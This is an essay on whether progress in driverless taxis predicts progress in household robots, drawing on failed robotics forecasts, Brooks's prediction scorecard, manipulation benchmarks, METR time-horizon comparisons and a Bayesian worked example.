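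### iRobot's beachhead

iRobot had a better starting point than a race in the desert, since it had already sold millions of robots. O'Brien (2016), in *iRobot CEO says vacuum cleaners clear path to robot future*, reports that Colin Angle, the chief executive, called automated vacuums a "beachhead" for practical robotics. The Roomba's mapping software could be a building block for a machine that fetched a glass of water.

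By January 2020, iRobot had prototype arms in its laboratory and was working on a helper that could load dishes, pick up clothes and bring food to the table, according to IndustryWeek's *iRobot Developing 'Rosie' that Washes Dishes, Sets Table* (2020). The helper was at least five years from sale. The arm technology came from iRobot's former military division, and the company had not known how to use it in ordinary homes. Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, said advances in computer vision and home mapping had now made such devices possible. Angle, who already had a successful product, was clearly reasoning from navigation to manipulation.

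iRobot went bankrupt before it could test the idea. Its sale to Amazon fell through in January 2024, after a year in which revenue had dropped by 25%. iRobot (2024) then announced that it would cut 31% of its staff and pause all work unrelated to floor care. That included a robotic lawn mower, which had been in development since at least 2016 and was supposed to be the main new product of 2020. A mower needs no arms, so iRobot had trouble extending its business even within navigation.

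iRobot still had 42% of the US market for robot vacuums when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 (Liebergall, 2025, *Roomba bites the dust*). WBUR's *Mass.-based iRobot files for bankruptcy protection; will be taken private under restructuring* (2025) mentions increased competition and layoffs. Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that made many of iRobot's vacuums, now owns the company. iRobot has not said whether it will go beyond floor cleaning (Demaitre, 2026, *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*).

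Angle, like Moravec, was relying on vacuum sales to pay for robot arms. The bankruptcy was a business failure, so it is poor evidence about whether a robot that can map a kitchen is close to being able to load the dishwasher.

iRobot's founders had already noticed how little carried over. When the Roomba had been on sale for almost four years, an interviewer asked Helen Greiner, another founder, why no robots for other household jobs had followed. Greiner replied that iRobot had just launched a floor washer, but called it "a completely different robot", according to MIT Technology Review's *Will Home Robots Ever Clean Up?*. Angle himself said in Xconomy's *The iRobot Q&A* (2012) that the gap between a demonstration and a product was much larger for robots than for software.

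### Repeating a contest that had worked

DARPA's driving contests became famous for the major advances in driverless vehicles that followed, which an official quoted in DARPA (2014) said were sparked by the competitors' fresh thinking. The third contest, in 2007, moved from the desert to a staged city with other traffic.

In 2012, prompted by the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, the agency tried the same approach with a contest for disaster-zone robots. Pratt (2014), in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, cites a study that found small differences in the first 24 hours could have stopped events from getting out of control. *Two Carnegie Mellon teams get nod to compete in DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2012) notes that carmakers were by then installing driver-assistance systems, and expresses hope that the new contest would have a similar effect on disaster response. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest,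 expected it to produce advances that were otherwise 10 to 15 years away, according to Robohub.

This was a bet on method transfer, and the method was the contest itself. Nobody expected a humanoid to learn from a car's data.

The 2013 trials were easier than a real disaster would be. Teams had half an hour for each task, could reset the robot between tasks and stayed in constant contact with it. Even so, only four of the 16 teams scored any points for driving a car, six years after driverless cars had handled city traffic in the 2007 contest. A driverless car's computer controls the steering directly, whereas a humanoid has to use a steering wheel and pedals made for people.

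Nearly two dozen robots entered the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015, where the tasks included walking through rubble and turning valves (DARPA, 2015). A video of robots falling over got much of the attention. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) judged the whole competition a failure, while Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) told readers not to take the falls too seriously.

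The falls at the 2015 finals were a poor guide to the long run, since the first desert race had also gone badly and self-driving cars still reached the public. Benjie Holson could buy a Waymo ride 17 years after the 2007 city contest, and 17 years after the 2015 finals would be 2032. Pratt's forecast was bolder, though, and looks wrong, because eleven years after the finals even the Optimus robots in Tesla's own factories stay in supervised areas.

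Hardware was one weakness in the forecast. A team entering the desert race could start with an ordinary car and add sensors and computers. Teams could not buy an equivalent humanoid, and DARPA paid Boston Dynamics to build six for the best teams, according to *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, an encyclopedia article. Demand probably mattered as well. Carmakers could sell a partial success, such as automatic braking, to millions of drivers, but few organisations buy robots for nuclear accidents.

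### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to automate. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules that could reproduce a driver's judgement. This was reasonable in 2004, when the vehicle that went furthest in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, stopped after 7.4 miles. But Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads five years later.

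Levy and Murnane based their view of driving on a theory that computers can only follow rules people can spell out, rather than on what other robots could do. Developers got around that limit partly by having software learn from examples. The same theory would have ruled out washing a greasy pan, which robots have also since learned to do.

Rodney Brooks has also been too pessimistic about driving at least once. His record is unusually easy to check because he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since.

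### Brooks's scorecard

Most of the predictions give a year before which something will not happen. The last column below is based mainly on the grades in Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and on his July 2026 update.

| Prediction | Not before | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something similar about eight years early |
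| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely correct |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None |
| Laboratory robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | None |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | None close |
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Large language models, in 2023 |

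Brooks doesn't fully accept that the first prediction failed. Waymo's cars get help from remote staff, and they often drop him somewhere other than his house. But in July he agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50-city prediction. By that standard, the 2032 prediction was wrong or very nearly wrong.

Brooks's 50-city prediction should still prove correct, but Waymo has already expanded faster than he assumed. He assumed that it would reach ten cities in 2026 and would then need five times as many to reach 50. It had reached 14 by the autumn, so it would need between three and four times as many.

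Brooks says that his predictions have held up well overall and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. Their format makes that easier to claim, because "not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens earlier. A forecaster who named 2100 for everything would have an almost perfect record. Predictions that also give a latest date are harder to satisfy. Brooks expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. He now considers the 2027 date safe but thinks the 2031 date is in grave danger of being wrong.

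His standards for home robots are strict too. He doesn't count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children, or humanoids filmed in tidy sets. He also runs Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

The table still contains useful evidence about prediction across domains, because the same expert set earliest dates for driving and for the home on the same day. A very capable driverless taxi arrived years before its date, but he had expected more progress by now on the home and delivery tasks. If success in driving strongly predicted success in the home, or the reverse, the home tasks should also have progressed at least slightly faster than he expected. This is only one person's list, and another expert's dates might have made the two domains look more alike.

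Brooks himself has reasoned from driving to humanoids, but pessimistically. In January 2026 he asked sarcastically how hard it could be for Tesla to control a humanoid with around 80 joints if it couldn't make a car drive safely with three controls. His doubts about the robot have held up better than the reason he gave for them, since Tesla's taxis drove millions of kilometres without a driver later that year, while its robots still couldn't do general tasks.

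Brooks notes that former chief executives of iRobot and of Cruise, General Motors' failed robotaxi company, now run start-ups building home robots, an optimistic bet that is still unresolved. If either start-up does much better than rivals whose founders have no such background, that would be some evidence that methods transfer from one domain to another.

### A slow product or a wrong inference?

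Even forecasts within one domain are often far too early. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. The executives had already seen cars drive themselves, but they underestimated how long it would take to turn that into a product.

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment. A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and large-scale deployment usually takes decades more. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In August 2026 he put Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco at about 4,000 vehicles, still a tiny share of the city's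 cars.

The Carnegie Mellon vehicle of 1995 shows why the last part takes so long. If a drive across the US takes 50 hours, a car that drives itself 95% of the time still needs a person to drive for two and a half hours. Such a car makes an impressive demonstration but can't work as a driverless taxi. Moravec described the same problem in factories, where customers returned mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He estimated that buyers needed a robot to run for six months without trouble.

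One way to separate the two kinds of error is to check whether anyone demonstrated the predicted skill by the predicted date. If there was a convincing demonstration but no product, the inference across domains may have been sound and deployment slow. If no one demonstrated the skill, the inference probably failed. Brooks makes this distinction in his list for the robot that can get around a home, giving earliest dates of 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

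| Forecast | State of the success it started from | Did the predicted skill appear in a demonstration? | Main thing that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 2008 | Simple vacuums on sale, cars only in contests | No | Learning |
| Gates, 2007 | Cars only in contests | Can't be judged, since he gave no date | Learning |
| DARPA, 2012 | Driver assistance on sale, driverless cars in testing | Partly, with operators helping | Hardware and reliability |
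| iRobot, 2020 | Mapping vacuums on sale | Prototype arms only | Money |

By this test, Moravec's forecast is the clearest example of faulty inference. The DARPA case at least partly reflects slow deployment, since robots did walk and turn valves in 2015.

The failed forecasts in the table are a good reason to distrust inferences from demonstrations, but a weaker reason to distrust inferences from Waymo. When Moravec, Gates and DARPA pointed to driving, the public could not yet buy a ride in a driverless car. They treated an impressive demonstration as if driving were nearly solved, then reasoned from it to something harder. Someone who reasons from driving in 2026 starts from a commercial service that carries passengers every day. Only iRobot reasoned from a product that mature, and it ran out of money before its forecast could come true.

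### Famous failures are a biased sample

People remember forecasts that were vivid and wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasts come true, and people remember 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They will remember 56 failures and six successes, and conclude that about 90% of such forecasts fail, when the true figure is 70%.

Moravec's forecast of a universal robot is easy to mock, but few people remember that his essay also correctly predicted that vacuum cleaners would map the house.

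Some well-known disappointments in robotics don't belong in the sample of forecasts. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube after training in simulation, and by 2021 it had closed its robotics team. A laboratory can drop a project for many reasons, so the closure doesn't show that a forecast about household robots was wrong. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, failed as a business and closed in 2018, but its robots did useful work. It sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, and one Sawyer ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before its owners shut it down in late 2025.

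To sample forecasts fairly, a researcher would need to choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The researcher might take every dated prediction about robots from a few magazines and one conference between 1980 and 2015, record which success, if any, each was based on, and decide what would count as its coming true before looking up the result. The sample would have to include predictions that no further success would follow, such as Levy and Murnane's.

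Even that would measure only how accurate forecasters are. To measure predictive value, the researcher would also need to compare how often a second domain advanced soon after a breakthrough in the first with how often it advanced without one. A list of failed forecasts covers only cases where the first domain succeeded and the second didn't. It leaves out cases where both advanced, where neither did, and where only the second did.

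The sample would still be small, because robots have reached everyday commercial use in only a few domains, such as factory work, vacuuming and now driving. Many of the forecasts would also be based on the same few successes, so a hundred predictions based on DARPA's desert race would count as little more than one independent test.

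## How uneven are robots' abilities today, and do they improve at the same pace?

Moravec, Gates and DARPA each reasoned from one or two striking successes, without a systematic record of what other robots could do. Forecasters now have more evidence. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI, and other researchers have since measured how quickly robots are improving.

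### Fourteen tasks in five grades

Rivière and Denain judged the best autonomous robot they could find for each task, whatever its shape. They considered its reliability, speed compared with a person's, cost, operating limits, and ability to cope with new objects and places.

| Grade | Meaning | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
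| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sort packages on a conveyor | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | | | Carry a person around a building; deliver food |
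| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Pick and place varied items | | Inspect things underwater |

Robots are clearly better at navigation than at manipulation, but their manipulation skills range from very reliable to very limited. Roboticists say warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time at picking up books, bottles and bags of sweets. The best furniture-assembly robot positions only one type of plank, and a person drives in the screws. Warehouse picking is easier because the task is simple and a company can design the warehouse around its robot.

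The gap between navigation and manipulation also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They graded only three navigation tasks, and the underwater one excludes handling anything. Robots that carry people or supplies around airports and hospitals mostly work in buildings that are already mapped. Navigation would probably have received a lower grade if the task had been to carry a passenger through an unfamiliar hospital.

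### Where robots coped with unfamiliar homes

In most of the demonstrations, developers had fine-tuned the robot for one task in one setting. Rivière and Denain therefore advise readers to assume that a skill doesn't transfer unless someone has shown that it does. A robot that has learned to turn one key in one lock has little practical use, since a simpler machine could do that job.

Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Its predecessor, π0.5, tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes after training on data from about 104 other homes. It did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try.

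These results show that robots can cope with new rooms, but much of the variety in housework comes from the state of the objects. Loading an almost full dishwasher takes different movements from loading an empty one, and dried egg is harder to remove than fresh egg. Rivière and Denain found no tests that varied these conditions.

### Which grades are out of date?

Laundry is the strongest candidate for promotion to pilot deployment. DYNA Robotics had already folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Rivière and Denain kept the task at "validated in lab" because towels vary much less than a family's clothes. But Physical Intelligence's robot was by then working mostly unaided at a cleaning business, which counts as a pilot even if it doesn't prove the robot could handle any household's washing.

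The grade for sorting packages may have been too low from the start. Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial use, but Ambi Robotics had been sorting packages for customers for years. However, Rivière and Denain graded a harder version of the task, in which the robot also had to turn packages or spread them out so that a scanner could read the barcodes.

Other results show new abilities but don't change a grade. In February no robot had closed a rubbish bag, but by July Gemini Robotics 2 could sometimes tie one. It still hadn't taken the bag out of the bin and carried it outside.

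Progress on simple tasks can also make robots seem closer to finishing a whole job than they are. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that robots succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, a set of short simulated manipulation tasks, but completed only 12.4% of the household tasks in another benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K.

### The state of driverless taxis

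Rivière and Denain called self-driving cars widely deployed but didn't grade them. By their criteria, driverless taxis belong in the top grade. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. By the end of that month, Tesla's taxis had driven less than 1% as many driverless miles as Waymo's.

It is harder to establish how safe the cars are, because traffic deaths are rare. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car in all 270 million miles, a 95% confidence interval would include true rates of up to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US average.

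Injuries are much more common, so researchers can draw conclusions from them sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. The researchers worked for Waymo. Their comparison covered ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo suspended its service in May 2026. The evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers is therefore good for city streets but much weaker for fast roads.

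### Does success at one manipulation task predict success at another?

A forecaster who asks whether skill at one task predicts skill at another might want to know whether a robot that can stack bowls can also stand up a bottle, or whether the policy that is best at stacking bowls will also be best at standing up a bottle. The answers can differ, because a policy could be the best at both tasks and still fail with the bottle nearly every time.

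*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose AI models on a real two-armed robot. The models chose where each gripper should go, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The five stronger models each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. But when all nine models tried to stand up two bottles, only six of 180 attempts got one bottle upright, and none got both. The bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach, and the software restricted how far the grippers could tilt. Tasks that sound similar can therefore have very different success rates because of small differences in setup.

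Robots with learned policies are uneven too. In *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots with jointed hands, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded 24.4% of the time overall. Its success rate was 28% on one group of long tasks it had practised, but less than 4% on another, which involved arranging objects. Adding demonstrations of related tasks raised its success rate on new tasks by 0 to 10 percentage points.

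A robot that is competent at each step of a task can still fail simply because the task is long. *LADDER* (2026) tested a policy that completed 26.9% of tasks with two subgoals and none with five. A better system, which planned the steps and checked each one from the robot's joint readings, completed 58.4% and 8.3% of them. If every subgoal had been equally hard and failures had been independent, its success rate with two subgoals would have implied about 26% with five. Success on short tasks was therefore a poor guide to success on long ones, even after allowing for the extra chances to fail.

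### Do the same policies keep winning?

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, tested this with 395,092 simulated attempts by 44 policies. They gave each policy a capability and each task a difficulty, so that, before a correction for each policy's strengths on particular benchmarks:

probability of success ÷ probability of failure = capability ÷ difficulty

The left-hand side is the odds of success. If a policy's capability equals a task's difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1 and it succeeds half the time. If its capability doubles, its odds become 2 to 1 and it succeeds 67% of the time.

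The researchers then hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on another. They compared these predictions with a simple guess, the average score of the other policies. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Results used | Results predicted | Error | Error of the simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (two arms) | RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 8.3 | 18.5 |
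| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | RoboDojo (two arms) | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| LIBERO (one arm) | SimplerEnv (one arm) | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| SimplerEnv (one arm) | LIBERO (one arm) | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| LIBERO (one arm) | RoboDojo (two arms) | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | LIBERO (one arm) | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| RoboDojo (two arms) | LIBERO (one arm) | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| LIBERO (one arm) | RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 12.9 | 10.1 |

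Using results from robots with the same number of arms reduced prediction error by roughly half or more. Between one-armed and two-armed robots, the effect ranged from a substantial reduction in error to an increase. Each comparison used only 8 to 14 policies, so the exact figures are uncertain. Fine-tuning explains some of the prediction errors. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of attempts on LIBERO, for which its developers had fine-tuned it, but ranked 38th of the 44 policies in general capability.

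High scores can also come from weaknesses in the benchmark. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with several popular benchmarks, including shortcuts that let a policy succeed without the intended skill. In the Calvin simulator, shuffling the blocks' positions made every tested policy perform worse, even though each position was within the range used in training.

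Policy rankings agree even less across real robots than across simulated ones. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned policies on 20 tasks divided among four kinds of robot, using 100 demonstrations per task. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. Knowing which policy was best on one robot was therefore almost no help in predicting which would be best on another. Rankings before fine-tuning were also a poor guide to rankings afterwards. The study compared only five policies, and because each robot had its own tasks, it can't separate the effect of the robot's body from that of the task.

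The number of arms also mattered in *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which gave every policy 50 demonstrations of each real-world task. On two-armed tasks, a method called Diffusion Policy rose to second place with 35.8%, while another, ACT, fell to 2.5%.

### Which skills help a robot learn others?

Two skills may also be linked because learning one makes the other easier to learn. In an undergraduate thesis, *Quantifying the Generalization Value of Pretraining Tasks in Robotic Manipulation*, Namra Patel (2025) measured this for three simulated tasks: grasping a cube, placing it on a pad, and passing it from one arm to the other. Patel trained a small policy on 50 demonstrations of one task, then fine-tuned it on another.

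Grasping practice raised the best success rate at placing the cube from 74% to 86%, and the policy reached 50% success in a third of the training time. Practice at placing or passing the cube raised grasping success from 84% to 98% and 96%, respectively. But practice at the simpler tasks, grasping and placing, did not substantially raise the best success rate at passing the cube between arms. A policy trained from scratch reached 50% success on this handover, but one that had practised placing the cube never did.

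Failure at a basic skill can be more informative than success. A robot that can't grasp will fail at the handover, which begins with a grasp, but one that can grasp may still be unable to coordinate two arms.

The policies also got worse at their original task after being fine-tuned on a second one. Their best success rate on the original task was then between 24% and 64%, and their average was near zero. A robot may therefore have learned two skills at different times without ever having both at once.

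The individual gains are uncertain because Patel trained each policy once and tested it 50 times at each stage. A rise from 74% to 86% could be luck, especially since each figure is the best result from many stages. Patel's policies also had much narrower training than π0.7, which learned many tasks together.

### How METR compared driving with software

The results so far compare levels of ability. To compare rates of improvement, researchers need a unit that applies to very different tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses the time a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds in half its attempts. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon might take only ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

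METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied this idea to nine benchmarks and to Tesla's driving system. For the benchmarks, it fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

natural log of the odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

Here β measures how strongly a task's length affects the odds of success. It was about 0.6 for METR's software tasks, so halving a task's length multiplied those odds by about 1.8.

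Driving needed another method, because nobody had given the car a set of tasks of different lengths. METR used drivers' reports of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software went between disengagements, the moments when a person takes over. It converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate:

time horizon = ln 2 × average time between disengagements

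With one disengagement every 100 minutes on average, for instance, half of all 69-minute drives would finish without one.

In software and reasoning, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's horizon doubled only about once every 20 months. Even small differences in these rates compound into large gaps over five years.

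| Rate | Doublings in five years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 a year (Tesla) | 3 | 8-fold |
| One every six months | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| One every four months | 15 | 33,000-fold |
| One every two months | 30 | a billion-fold |

A 100-minute horizon that grew 33,000-fold would be about six years long. Billion-fold growth would make it about 200,000 years long, so the fastest rate is unlikely to last.

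Newer data have kept the software estimate near the middle of that range. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that using a larger set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which would mean about 16,000-fold growth in five years. But the best models are now exceeding what the test can reliably measure. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

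### Why the two rates are not directly comparable

A ten-hour drive is much like ten one-hour drives in a row, so a longer time horizon for a self-driving car mostly means fewer mistakes per hour. METR's long software tasks are single projects, such as tracking down a fault when each fix reveals another. These may demand abilities that a one-hour task doesn't. METR deliberately doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

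The difference would disappear if long tasks were just chains of equally hard steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model in which each step fails independently with a small probability, so halving that probability doubles the length of task a system can complete. If software worked this way, its horizon would measure errors per step, much as Tesla's does. However, METR found that length strongly affects difficulty in some fields but hardly at all in others, such as answering questions about videos.

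The driving data are also poor. They come from Tesla owners who volunteered them and who may use FSD mainly where they expect it to work well. A driver may take over out of nervousness or impatience, so a disengagement isn't necessarily an error. METR considered the lack of Waymo data a bigger problem. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR found this hard to interpret. The rate of 0.6 doublings a year describes one company's consumer software up to 2025 and is weak evidence about the best driverless cars.

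METR listed RLBench among its data, but the article gives no growth rate for manipulation. Human time may be a bad unit for manipulation because how long a task takes may not reflect how hard it is for a robot. A person can turn a sock inside out in a few seconds, while a warehouse robot can spend all day moving boxes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of METR's method, suggests that robotics may need a different measure of difficulty.

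### A way to track manipulation

Yang and colleagues' scale avoids this problem by estimating each task's difficulty from how often policies fail at it. It is also the first measurement of the pace of progress in manipulation as a whole. From December 2022 to October 2026, the average new policy's odds of success on a given task doubled every 8.5 months. For record-setting policies, the odds doubled about every 21 months until June 2026, when the pace abruptly increased to a doubling about every two months.

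Using odds also allows a rough comparison with METR's results. When the distance between disengagements is much longer than a trip, doubling that distance roughly doubles the odds of finishing the trip without a disengagement. For software, a β of 0.6 means that the odds take slightly longer to double than the horizon does.

| Field | Period | Time for the odds on a fixed task to double |
|---|---|---|
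| Software | 2024 to 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Tesla's driving | up to 2025 | about 20 months |
| Simulated manipulation, record holders | December 2022 to June 2026 | about 21 months |
| Simulated manipulation, record holders | June to October 2026 | 2 months |

For more than three years, the best manipulation policies seem to have improved about as slowly as Tesla's driving system. The match is partly a coincidence, because only four record holders determine the earlier manipulation rate, and a doubling time from 6 to 27 months would fit the data. The estimate also depends heavily on RT-1, an early Google policy that was tested on only one of the four benchmarks.

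### Is the recent acceleration real?

The raw scores also show the acceleration. On the version of RoboTwin 2.0 with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to test memory, precision, long tasks and unfamiliar instructions, the best score doubled from 21% to 42% in four months.

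Six of the eight best policies are world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Two months of records from a new kind of model could be the start of a trend or a single jump. Scores also tend to rise quickly on a new benchmark while developers learn how to train for it. The current leader, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, has results only on RoboDojo, so its performance on the other three benchmarks is unknown.

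General-purpose models are also improving at robot tasks. In August 2026, *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, from the US think tank FAI, argued that robotics depended only weakly on the best general models, because developers mostly scaled up their own models with their own data. Among Yang and colleagues' 44 policies, GPT-5.5 ranks 39th and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, ranks sixth, though neither had any robot training. These models also have different strengths, scoring 12 points higher than the scale predicted on open-ended tasks, but 7 points lower on precise tasks and 9 points lower on long ones.

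Leet and colleagues found that general-purpose models also improved rapidly on real robot arms, with the best average score doubling every 54 days from July to October 2026. That pace can't continue for long, because the best model already scores 48% and one more doubling would nearly reach the maximum. The scores also include credit for partial progress, and few attempts finished the whole task. The fastest model needed about a minute for each small step, such as putting one object in a safe, at a cost of $4.51.

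Yang and colleagues expect the RoboDojo benchmark to be nearly saturated by about September 2027, when the best policy should succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. A robot with that success rate would be very unreliable in a home. Homes also vary in ways that simulators only partly reproduce, and even the variation in RoboTwin 2.0 cuts a typical success rate from 50% to 8%.

No comparable series tracks real robots doing the same household tasks year after year, so we can't tell how much of the progress in simulation carries over to real kitchens, or whether household robots are now improving faster than driverless cars. Such a series would be expensive because people have to put the objects back after every attempt. Nguyen and colleagues have started building the capacity to produce one. They have more than 100 robots and a staff of full-time operators, and their first results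 come from six weeks of trials that began in September 2026.

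## How much should progress in driving change a forecast for household robots?

Without a long record of real robots doing housework, forecasters fall back on indirect evidence, and Waymo's success is the best-known example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much it should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the prediction will come true, divided by its probability if the prediction will fail.

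### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster who hasn't yet considered driverless taxis gives capable household robots a 20% chance of arriving within five years. She thinks the taxis had a 90% chance of succeeding by now if the robots will arrive in that time, and a 60% chance if they won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

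Suppose instead she learns that a robot has passed a trial of several chores in homes it had never been in. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if household robots are going to arrive and 0.1 if they aren't. The ratio is 6, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and her forecast goes from the same 20% to 60%.

Driverless taxis are weaker evidence about household robots because they had a good chance of succeeding whether or not household robots do. Better cameras, detailed maps and billions of dollars could put driverless cars on the road even if nobody ever taught a robot to grip a wet glass.

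| Starting forecast | Taxis succeed | Taxis fail | Home trial succeeds | Home trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1% | 24% | 2% |
| 20% | 27% | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 86% | 31% |

With these numbers, failure in driving would have changed the forecast more than success does. If companies couldn't get a car to avoid obstacles reliably, they would be unlikely to build a robot that could work in a kitchen. Someone who became more pessimistic about household robots in 2018 because self-driving cars were late should now reverse that change, but has little reason to become much more optimistic than they were before it.

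The true probabilities are unknown, but the evidence on transfer suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1. Road video added at most a few successes to a robot arm's record, and Tesla's driving experience hasn't given its Optimus robot a visible lead. The ratio should be somewhat higher because the two fields share models. A ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 seems defensible, which would raise a 20% forecast to between 22% and 27%.

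### Counting the same progress twice

Even that small increase may be too much for someone who already follows AI in general. To see why, suppose that taxis succeed with probability 0.96 if general AI progress is fast and 0.36 if it is slow, and that nothing else connects them to household robots. Suppose also that fast progress has a probability of 0.9 in worlds where the robots arrive and 0.4 in worlds where they don't. These numbers reproduce the ones in the first example:

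taxis succeed, if robots arrive: (0.9 × 0.96) + (0.1 × 0.36) = 0.9

taxis succeed, if they don't: (0.4 × 0.96) + (0.6 × 0.36) = 0.6

A forecaster who learns that general progress is fast should multiply her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which raises her forecast from 20% to 36%. If she then learns that the taxis succeeded, she should stay at 36%, because with fast progress the taxis had a 0.96 chance of succeeding whether or not the robots arrive. Multiplying her odds by 1.5 as well would count the same progress twice and take her to 46%.

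Real driverless taxis probably provide a little extra evidence about household robots, because they show, for instance, that a company can turn a machine-learning system into a physical service that the public will pay for. If that made their success slightly more likely in worlds where household robots arrive (0.98) than in worlds where they don't (0.93), her forecast would rise from 36% to 37%.

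General AI progress is also more directly relevant to manipulation than progress in driving is. Anthropic had general-purpose models supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controlled a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognising when an action was about to fail, and the strongest ones helped with tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. On other tasks, the VLA did slightly better without a supervisor.

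### Why people are a misleading comparison

People learn to drive after years of using their hands on cups, buttons and shoelaces, so nearly every adult who can drive can also load a dishwasher. A Waymo car drives without any of those earlier skills, so its driving doesn't mean it is close to being able to do the dishes. It can't close its own doors, and Brooks reports that Waymo relies on gig workers, who sign up through an app, to shut the ones passengers leave open.

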